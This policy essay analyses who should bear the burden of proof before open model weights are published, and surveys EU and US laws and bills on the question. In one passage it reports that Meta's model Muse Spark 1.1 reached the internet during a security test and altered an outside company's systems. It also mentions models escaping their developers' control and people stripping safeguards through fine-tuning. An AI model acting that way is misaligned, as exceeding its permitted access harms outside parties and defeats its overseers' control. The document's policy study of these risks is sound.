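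The old chemicals law shows the risk of giving the government the burden of persuasion without the power to obtain evidence, but the task would be more manageable for AI. About 62,000 chemicals were in use when the EPA compiled its first inventory, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy group, counts roughly five frontier AI labs and suggests that the government could run the assessments itself. However, acting late is less useful for open weights than for chemicals. A late ban on a chemical still stops further production, but a ban imposed a year after a model's weights are published would achieve very little because copies would already be in circulation.

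### How sure is sure enough

A standard of proof implies a judgement about which mistake is worse. We can work out that judgement with a simple model in which the weights are either safe or dangerous to publish.

Let B be the benefit that society loses by keeping safe weights private, leaving out anything people could get from hosted access. Let H be the net harm of publishing dangerous weights, and let p be the probability that they are dangerous. Keeping the weights private counts as zero. Publishing them is then worth, on average:

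(1 − p) × B − p × H

This is positive when p is below B/(B + H). If H is 99 times B, the limit is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%.

| Harm of a bad release, compared with the benefit of a good one | Publish if the probability of danger is below |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 19 times | 5% |
| 99 times | 1% |
| 999 times | 0.1% |

The first row shows the ordinary civil standard, under which a law would block publication only if danger is more likely than not. This standard treats withholding a safe model as just as bad as publishing a dangerous one, which is reasonable for some risks, such as a small increase in spam, but hard to defend for pandemics.

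A comparable model that people can already download reduces both H and B. The limit depends on their ratio, so the existing model can raise the limit without automatically making publication acceptable. Suppose that H starts at 99 times B, and that the existing model cuts the added harm by 90% and the added benefit by half. The ratio falls from 99 to about 20, and the limit rises from 1% to almost 5%.

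No regulator can measure B and H precisely, so the formula is mainly useful for making people state their assumptions. Anyone who wants a 1% limit has to defend the claim that a bad release does about 99 times as much harm as a good release does good, while a 50% limit requires defending the claim that the harm and the benefit are equal.

### What the option to wait adds

Because nobody can recall published weights, H is higher, and a developer who publishes today gives up the chance to make a better decision next month.

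Suppose H is 99 times B and the probability of danger is 0.5%, which is under the 1% limit. Publishing now is worth 0.995 − 0.495 = 0.5, measured in units of B. But suppose a month's delay would cost 10% of the benefit and allow a test that fails 90% of dangerous models and passes 95% of safe ones. If the developer publishes only after a pass, the expected value is:

0.995 × 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.005 × 0.1 × 99 ≈ 0.80

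Waiting is clearly better, even though the model already met the limit. With these figures, publishing immediately is better only if the probability of danger is below about 0.16%.

But if the developer waits a month and learns nothing, the value falls to about 0.40, because people have lost a tenth of the benefit and the danger is the same. The option to wait justifies a stricter limit only when someone will use the time to learn more. Delay can also do permanent damage, for instance if a hospital suffers a break-in that a local model would have helped it prevent. Any estimate of the value of waiting should subtract such losses.

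### One case, two verdicts

The developer in the earlier example has six months of hosted use without incident and a passed test. Before considering this evidence, the regulator puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 20%. The harm in question requires changed weights, and nobody could have run an altered model on the developer's servers, so the clean hosted record leaves the estimate at 20%. The test described above has a sensitivity of 90% (the share of dangerous models that fail) and a specificity of 95% (the share of safe models that pass).

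In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models in this position, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. If 20 of the dangerous models and 760 of the safe ones pass the test, 20 of the 780 models that pass are dangerous. A pass therefore lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 2.6%.

| Evidence | Probability of danger | If the developer must show under 1% | If the government must show over 50% |
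|---|---|---|---|
| Clean hosted record only | 20% | Weights stay private | Developer may publish |
| Clean record and a passed test | 2.6% | Weights stay private | Developer may publish |
| Clean record and a failed test | 82% | Weights stay private | Weights stay private |

After a passed test, whichever side bears the burden of proof loses, even if both sides agree on every fact and on the figure of 2.6%. The developer can't show that the figure is below 1%, and the government can't show that it is anywhere near 50%.

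Neither result is obviously wrong. The strict rule holds back all 780 models that pass, including 760 safe ones, to stop 20 dangerous ones. This is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does more than 38 times as much harm as the benefit of releasing a safe one.

The developer could bring the figure below 1% with a test that caught a little over 96% of dangerous models, or with a second, fully independent test as good as the first, which would reduce it to about 0.3%. But two teams that use similar methods will tend to miss the same models. If the second test caught only half of the dangerous models that the first had missed, the figure would be about 1.4%, so the developer would still lose.

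The initial 20% matters just as much. If the regulator had started at 5%, passing the same test would have lowered the probability of danger to about 0.6%, and the developer would have won. Nobody can measure this initial figure well, and two honest officials might choose very different ones. Under a statute that requires "less than a 1% probability of danger", the outcome would therefore depend heavily on who picks the starting figure. A statute would be more predictable if it specified the test, its minimum sensitivity and the pass mark, and the legislature debated the probabilities beforehand.

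### The industry's argument in July 2026

The public argument about open weights has mostly been about bans, although the main companies involved say they oppose one. It intensified when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. US officials considered measures against Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent talked of sanctions over distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as sharing a position at odds with that of open-model advocates. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned that greater scrutiny could become regulatory capture, with safety rules that protect the largest companies from competitors.

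Two days later, Nvidia and 24 other organisations published their open letter. OpenAI and Google joined within days, according to *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that this left Anthropic as the most prominent holdout. Its chief executive replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban. Masnick was unconvinced. He accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good, and argued that restrictions would lead developers to build on foreign models instead.

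SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) showed how much the two sides agreed on. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* supports evaluation and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and speaks well of industry proposals to exempt weaker models built by start-ups and universities.

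They differ over what should happen before the evidence is available. The letter warns against "premature restrictions", which suggests that a developer could publish while the evidence was still unclear. Anthropic wants the tests to come first. Its statement says the risk of open models "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance", which implies a duty to produce evidence but doesn't settle which side should prevail if the tests are inconclusive. In the case above, both sides could support the test and still disagree about how to act on the 2.6% result.

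### Why the developer might carry the burden

The usual argument for placing the burden of proof on developers is that they hold the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, uses a version of this argument to support a model bill on strict liability, under which a victim wouldn't have to prove that a developer had been careless. "Victims can't prove what they can't see," it argues, because information about design, training and safety choices is held inside a few companies.

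Before weights are published, outsiders can test only what the developer lets them. This is a reason to put the burden on the developer, but it supports the burden of production (the duty to supply evidence) better than the burden of persuasion (the duty to prove the case). If the problem is access to evidence, a law could solve it by making the developer give evaluators the weights and its test records. The government could then try to prove danger with the same information.

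A better reason to put the burden of persuasion on the developer is that publishing weights is permanent, whereas a developer who is wrongly refused can come back with a better test. This reason is persuasive when the possible harm is large and further testing is possible, but it justifies very little for a small model that resembles dozens of others.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, adds an argument from consistency. Meta disclosed that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a security test and altered an outside company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing it less rigorously just because people will be able to download it.

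He also considers the objection that such tests are pointless because users can remove the developer's safeguards. He answers that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, by distillation or fine-tuning. That is true, but it understates how much easier removing them is for someone with the weights. A better answer is to require an adversarial fine-tuning test.

MacCarthy would ban models that fail, and argues that American hosting sites and cloud companies would have to comply. Enforcement would be much easier before the weights are released than after. But a developer outside US jurisdiction might still publish them, so the burden would fall mainly on companies US law can reach.

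### Why the government might carry it

Opponents of placing the burden of proof on developers say that it requires developers to prove a negative. No test can establish that nobody will ever find a dangerous use for a model, so a law that required this proof would in effect ban open weights.

However, a law doesn't have to require certainty. Drug companies never prove that a medicine is harmless to everyone. A developer can prove a bounded claim, such as that a specified attacker with a specified budget could not raise the model above a certain score. The objection is much stronger against extreme standards. If the starting suspicion is 20%, a developer would need to pass three fully independent tests like the one described earlier to bring it below 0.1%. That might be impossible in practice, since tests usually share some blind spots.

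In 2024 the US government favoured openness when the evidence was unclear. That July, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* concluded that there wasn't enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and act if the risk became unacceptable. In effect, those who wanted restrictions had to make the case for them, and the government took on much of the work of producing evidence. NTIA also noted that a US restriction would leave the risks in place if other capable countries didn't follow.

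That was a defensible reading of the evidence in 2024, but it gives a regulator little guidance on a 2026 model that can write working attacks on browsers. The NTIA itself expected the answer to change as evidence came in. A policy of watching for danger also depends on spotting it before a developer publishes the dangerous model.

The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024) took a position between the two. The group, convened at the Institute for Advanced Study, wanted "precautionary friction", meaning small delays and tests proportionate to the risk, and a strong policy bias towards openness. In terms of the burden of proof, this would mean that the developer has to produce evidence but usually wins a close case.

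### Whether publishing weights is speech

In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of speech might partly settle who must prove the case and how strongly. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. If publishing weights counts as speech, a law that requires permission to publish them is a prior restraint.

The argument goes back to Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s. The State Department refused permission. A federal appeals court sided with Bernstein because cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to express ideas to one another. The court later withdrew that opinion for a rehearing and the government settled, so the opinion isn't binding, though other courts have followed its reasoning.

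Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that no such right exists because weights mainly instruct a machine, and even an expert can't read billions of numbers and learn what they mean. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr: handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. Rozenshtein accepts that people may have a right to use a language model, much as they have a right to play a video game, but he points out that most of them can do so without the weights. Under a rule governing the move from hosted access to open weights, people would keep the hosted version while they waited.

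Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that model weights can be protected speech even though people can't read them, since nobody can read the grooves of a compact disc either. In his view, weights encode text that people selected and arranged, and the Supreme Court protects such editorial judgement even when algorithms carry it out. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would represent the world differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. Paradis would therefore apply strict scrutiny, which requires a restriction to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. He adds that national security laws sometimes survive this test.

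Rozenshtein's view seems closer to how people use weights, but no Supreme Court decision settles the matter. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulation. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, expects most current AI proposals to fail strict scrutiny, though his examples are restrictions on what models tell people, such as bans on AI companions for minors.

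In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think weights are probably not speech, but they also consider what those protections would require if a court disagreed. Under Supreme Court precedents on licensing, the government would need clear standards, a prompt decision and court review, and it would bear the burden of justifying a refusal. That burden conflicts directly with a drug-style rule, under which the applicant loses whenever the evidence is insufficient.

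How much the government would have to prove would depend on which precedents a court followed. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. One opinion would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In 1979, a lower court found enough danger to stop *The Progressive* from printing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

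Mark and Scher find a lower standard in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. They think a court might treat a model that helps people make biological weapons in a similar way, but would be more sceptical of abstract claims about losing control of AI. Courts have also upheld limits on software because of what it does, such as programs that break the copy protection on DVDs. But whether a model fails a biology test depends on what it writes, so a court might decide that the test restricts particular content and apply strict scrutiny.

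A statute could reduce the conflict by separating the two burdens. The developer would have to submit the results of specified tests. If the regulator refused permission, it would have to go to court quickly and prove, by the ordinary civil standard, that the model had missed the pass mark or that the developer hadn't run the test properly. The regulator could meet that burden without proving that a catastrophe was more likely than not. It would still have to convince the court, using the estimates of B and H, that the pass mark was justified.

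### Safe harbours

A safe harbour gives legal protection to anyone who meets a list of conditions. For open weights, it could let a developer publish a model's weights once the model had passed a set of tests, and the regulator could then intervene only with new evidence. The developer would know the requirements in advance, and nobody would have to agree on the exact probability of danger in each case.

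Most of the safe harbours on offer would limit developers' liability in exchange for disclosure. Illinois's SB 3444 would limit lawsuits against developers over critical harms, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that a developer would qualify if it hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. The federal RISE Act, which focuses on AI that professionals use, would make a similar trade, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. A court can learn from a published report what the developer knew, but publishing it doesn't make the model any less likely to be dangerous, so disclosure alone is a weak basis for permission to release weights.

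The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* comes closer. Leading labs want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. The institute proposes granting it if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations. Passing would oblige a lab to publish, so a lab that preferred to keep its weights private might want to fail. Evaluators would have to watch for models that looked more dangerous than they were, as well as models that looked safer.

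Any safe harbour based on a test accepts the risk that some models that pass are dangerous. In the worked case, it would allow the release of all 780 models that passed, including the 20 dangerous ones. A legislature might reasonably accept that risk for fraud but not for pandemics, so one safe harbour shouldn't cover every type of harm. The tests will also become less reliable as attackers improve. An expiry date would help, as would a rule that a developer loses protection if it knew of evidence that the test had missed something.

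The AI Policy and Governance Working Group offers a useful way to write the conditions, which is to specify what a threshold is about, how it is measured, the value that triggers action, and the action itself. For biology, the threshold could be about a model's ability to help a novice grow a virus, measured by its score on a named laboratory test after fine-tuning. If the model scored above 40%, its weights would have to stay private.

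A deadline can undo both the burden and the standard of proof. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed US framework that would make CAISI evaluate models before release but let developers go ahead if it didn't finish on time. The strength of the requirement would then depend on the agency's staffing. If CAISI could complete six of every ten evaluations by the deadline, developers could release the other four models without a finished evaluation, whatever standard of proof the statute set.

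Congress has previously let companies proceed when a regulator did not act in time. Under the 1938 drug law, an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected by a deadline. Under the original chemicals law, a company could generally start making a new chemical after 90 days if the EPA did nothing. Congress replaced both rules with a duty to decide, in 1962 for drugs and 2016 for chemicals. But an agency that can delay forever can block an application without ever justifying it, and the First Amendment cases on licensing require a prompt decision. One way to address both concerns would be to let the regulator extend its deadline only by asking a court and explaining which test was unfinished and when the result would arrive.

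## What current laws and bills require when weights are released

No law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to pass a specific test before publishing the weights of a model it already hosts. Most of the relevant laws focus on a model's first release, which for a hosted model is the day the API opens.

The EU has the AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports for the most capable models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress has not passed a comparable law. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills: a revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, and a group of senators has discussed another.

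| Law or proposal, with status in December 2026 | Does publishing hosted weights trigger a duty? | Evidence required | Who carries the burden | Can the government stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force; the code is voluntary) | Probably, for the most capable models | An updated risk assessment | The developer justifies the risk; the Commission justifies a restriction | Yes |
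| California SB 53 (in force) | Only if it counts as a substantially modified version | A published report | Nobody has to prove safety or danger | No |
| New York RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | No |
| US executive order, June 2026 | No | None; developers can volunteer a model for review | Nobody | Not under the voluntary scheme |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (in committee; since revised) | Yes, if the change calls for a risk assessment | A published report | The Commerce Department, for an emergency order | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk |
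| Anthropic's draft (leaked, under revision) | Outside evaluators check models | Evaluators' findings | The Commerce Department, in court | Yes, by court order |
| Senate duty of care (talks stalled) | Undecided | Proof of reasonable steps, on request | Undecided | Yes, with a role for the courts |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Tests before deployment | Results against federal standards | Mainly the developer | Yes |
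| MONITOR Act (introduced) | Approval before release | Independent verification | The developer | Yes, by withholding approval |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Yes | Tests that allow for later changes to the model | The developer had to take reasonable care; the state had to prove a violation | Yes, through the courts |

### The state laws

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from publicly releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a modified copy, would cause mass casualties or comparable harm. Developers would also have had to explain how their tests dealt with changes people might make after training, which comes close to requiring an adversarial fine-tuning test. Newsom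 objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size and ignored whether people were using them in high-risk settings.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Any developer must publish a report by the time it deploys a new frontier model (one whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations) or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

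It is doubtful whether SB 53's provision on substantially modified models covers the move from hosted access to open weights. The published file may be identical to the one the developer has been running for months, so it is hard to call it a modified version. SB 53 leaves each large developer to describe how it decides when a modification is substantial, so a developer could write that any publication of weights counts or leave the subject out.

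SB 53 gives some voluntary promises legal force. If a large developer's framework commits it to fine-tuning tests before any open release, skipping them would break the law and could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. But the developer doesn't need the state's permission to release a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI policy well beyond the state.

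New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that prohibition and mostly follows California's law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois also requires large developers to hire independent auditors. These rules could expose a careless developer after a release, but none of them requires evidence that a particular set of weights is safe to publish.

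### The European Union

The EU's AI Act attaches many of its duties to "placing on the market", which means first making a model available in the EU, whether through an API or as a download. A developer that has already offered a model through an API in the EU does not place it on the market again by publishing the weights.

For the most capable models, however, the duties continue after launch. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer can argue that its model is an exception but must substantiate the claim. Developers must evaluate these models, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce the risks.

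The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Its list of risk sources includes a model's release strategy and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. Safeguards have to be robust enough against threats, such as fine-tuning attacks, that arise from the way the developer distributes the model. Testers should try to draw out as much of the model's ability as a realistic attacker could.

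A developer that has signed the code must update its report to the EU's AI Office when it has reason to think that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. Publishing the weights would very likely undermine any justification that relied on filters and account bans. The deadline for the update is less certain. If a deliberate change to the model prompts the update, the developer must finish it before the change reaches the market. The wording leaves some room for a developer to argue that publishing unchanged weights changes the model's distribution, not the model itself, and that it can therefore finish the update afterwards. That reading would defeat much of the rule's purpose.

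The code also allows a lighter assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. This comparison of added risk is stricter than the ones developers usually make. The new model can't score materially higher on relevant tests, and it must have no known differences, including in what people can do with it, that would foreseeably increase the risk. A developer could therefore hardly use a hosted model as the reference for an open one.

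For weaker models, publishing the weights can reduce a developer's duties. The Act exempts models under free and open-source licences from some of its documentation rules, unless they pose systemic risk.

The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Act's preamble, enforcement may be harder once a model is open. Partly for that reason, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the systemic-risk threshold, or of knowing that it will. The Commission therefore has a good chance of knowing that a powerful model exists before anyone can download it, though it may not know when the developer plans to publish it.

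### Voluntary review in the United States

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework in which some frontier developers share models with the federal government before public release. Officials assess the models for risks to national security and cybersecurity.

In practice the government has more influence than this suggests. The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline came in the same month, and Hashim and colleagues say the administration's current approach amounts to approval before release. They also report that a White House task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Informal pressure can stop a release, but developers can't look up what evidence the government would accept, and foreign developers may have little reason to comply.

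### What triggers a report under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with this step more directly. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The bill requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a frontier model that is new or "includes a substantial modification". Unlike California's law, it defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, such as enabling a new way to fine-tune it, releasing a model weight or adding a new feature. A developer could therefore have to publish one report when it opens hosted fine-tuning and another when it releases the weights, even if the weights haven't changed.

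However, the definition also requires that the change be one that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer might argue that publishing a weak or familiar model needs no such assessment, and therefore no report. The bill requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write detailed criteria within 180 days, and these could settle the question by specifying that every publication of frontier weights meets the definition.

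The report has to include each assessment of catastrophic risk that the developer carried out under its safety framework, the results, and how far it used outside testers. Knowingly false statements are illegal, and penalties run to $1 million a day. But the evidence could still be thin for several reasons:

- The bill doesn't require an adversarial fine-tuning test. A developer could report only tests of the hosted version, unless the Under Secretary's rules asked for more.
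- Only developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years need a safety framework. A smaller developer might have no assessments to report.
- The developer can post the report and the weights in the same minute, so nobody has to read the evidence before people start downloading.

The 10²⁶ threshold also excludes many open models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 2.1 million processor-hours to train. At roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, that is at most about 8 × 10²⁴ calculations, less than a tenth of the threshold. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computation than the threshold, the Act would not cover those models until Congress amended it.

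### Whether a comparison with rival models would be enough

A developer whose model resembles existing open ones will want to argue that publishing it adds little risk. Two clauses in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk would determine whether this argument is valid under the Act.

One clause excludes the risk from information that a model produces if people can already find substantially similar information "from a source other than a foundation model", such as a textbook or a website. Kimi K3 is a foundation model, so a developer couldn't use this clause to excuse dangerous answers on the ground that K3 gives them too. California's law has the same exclusion.

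The other clause, which describes the harm, counts help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon as a catastrophic risk only if it is "assistance that is not publicly available". The clause doesn't exclude foundation models as a public source, and anyone can download K3. A developer could therefore claim that K3's help is publicly available, and that a new model offering the same help poses no catastrophic risk of this kind. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by referring to "expert-level assistance", whether or not people can get it elsewhere.

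When Congress puts a limit in one clause and leaves it out of another, courts often assume the omission was deliberate. That assumption favours the developer. The opposing argument is that this reading would make the exclusion's careful wording nearly useless, since dangerous information matters mostly because it helps people make weapons.

Judges could find both readings plausible, so a drafter who wants to rule out the comparison should add the same limit to both clauses.

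A developer that successfully argues that equivalent help is already public could also avoid the duty to report, by saying that publishing the weights doesn't "necessitate" a risk assessment and so isn't a substantial modification. But to know that its model and the public one are equivalent, the developer would need to test both with their safeguards removed. The sensible rule would require the developer to write the report and include this comparison, whatever the result.

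Even on the developer's reading, a comparison with rivals wouldn't cover the whole definition, which also includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escapes its developer's or user's control. Neither depends on what is publicly available. A comparison also can help only when a rival matches the model's capability. Z.ai could not have used one for GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code, which was well ahead of any other open model's.

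### What the auditors could do

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed auditor, which it calls an independent verification organisation. The requirement would cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An earlier draft set the threshold at $500 million in revenue, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, so the July text would leave out more of the companies that publish weights. Smaller developers that still need a safety framework would be audited yearly on whether they follow it, but not on whether it is adequate.

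The licensed auditors would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is the third of the four claims behind the word "safe". Because the definition refers to the benefits of the model rather than the benefits of publishing it, a model could pass even if releasing its weights would do more harm than good. Suppose a hosted model has benefits worth 100 and a catastrophic risk worth 10, and publication would add 5 to the benefits and 30 to the risk. The model would still pass, by 105 to 40.

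Auditors would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the government at least every six months. The ten days between Moonshot's hosted access and its release of open weights could fall between two reports. If new information or a material change to a model invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the auditor would have seven days to report it. The developer would then have a week to describe its response, and the auditor another week to give an opinion on that response. The developer wouldn't have to delay publication in the meantime. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after a substantial modification, but the weights might be public by then.

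An auditor also could not veto a release. A developer that received a bad assessment would have to describe what it had done or planned to do about the problems, but could still release the model unless federal rules required the corrections. The auditor's strongest power would be to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, which it would have to do within 72 hours of identifying the risk.

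### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could apply to "particular means or channels of access", so the Secretary could forbid a developer from publishing the weights but leave the hosted service running. That option suits decisions about releasing weights much better than an all-or-nothing ban.

The procedure has several stages:

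1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. The Secretary can replace it with a final order that lasts 90 days.
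4. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding based on the facts at each renewal.

A first block could therefore last up to 135 days. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could face ten years in prison.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but in federal contracting, where officials use it to suspend companies suspected of misconduct, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is less than the ordinary civil standard. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary appoints, presides over the hearing. A developer that loses can go to a federal court in Washington once the order is final, but the court can overturn the order only if the developer shows that it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.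 The lack of ordinary court review before the order is final could also prompt a First Amendment challenge.

The bill defines "imminent" more broadly than the everyday meaning, to cover a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of serious harm. On that wording, the risk has to exist now, but the attack could come later. This matters for open weights because an attacker could need months to fine-tune a model and plan an attack. A judge might still expect "imminent" to mean that the harm is close, which could exclude most dangers of open weights.

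The biggest problem is that an order is useful only if it comes before the weights are published, and the developer doesn't have to announce publication in advance. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act together with them. It covers fine-tuned versions of the model, but it generally doesn't bind a stranger who already has a copy. An audit or a news report might alert the Secretary before a release, but a legal duty to give, say, 30 days' notice would be more reliable.

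The July text would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It would stop states from imposing new duties in the same area, such as requiring approval before a release. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of an updated bill on 19 November. Hashim and colleagues note that the revision no longer overrides stronger state laws and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with Trahan, has not formally joined it.

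### Making the government go to court

Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October, would make a release harder to stop. The government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

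The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or outside evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, though they would have to report imminent risks within 72 hours.

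There is a reasonable case for involving a neutral judge, who would protect developers from orders based on weak evidence or political hostility. In June the government took Fable 5 offline without having to convince a court. But in the earlier example of a passed test and a 2.6% probability of danger, Commerce would have almost no chance of persuading a court that catastrophe was imminent, and no later ruling could recall the weights after release. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

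Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary might be able to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would put the burden of production on the developer, but only when the secretary asked.

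It is less clear who would have to go to court. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that federal courts would be involved if the government wanted to block a release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a company challenging the government's decision. If the government has to sue, the company may be free to publish the weights until a judge orders it to wait, whereas if the company has to sue, the weights stay private in the meantime. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

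### Making the developer qualify first

The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would put more of the burden on developers. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. Maloy, its Republican sponsor, wants companies to "show they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

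Under the discussion draft that followed, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment. Hashim and colleagues report that models would have to meet federal safety standards, and that the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government would produce much of the evidence itself instead of relying on developers to report their own failures. A model that didn't meet the standards would stay private, even if no one had proved that a disaster was close.

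The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, is the closest of the proposals to drug law. It would create a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the verification.

How these bills apply to open weights depends largely on what "release" and "deployment" mean. If the terms covered only a model's first launch, a developer could qualify with a heavily filtered hosted version and publish the weights later without another test. A bill could close that gap by listing the publication of weights as a separate trigger, as the FRONTIER Act does. The approval would also have to specify the form of access, so that a developer allowed to host a model couldn't publish its weights under the same approval.

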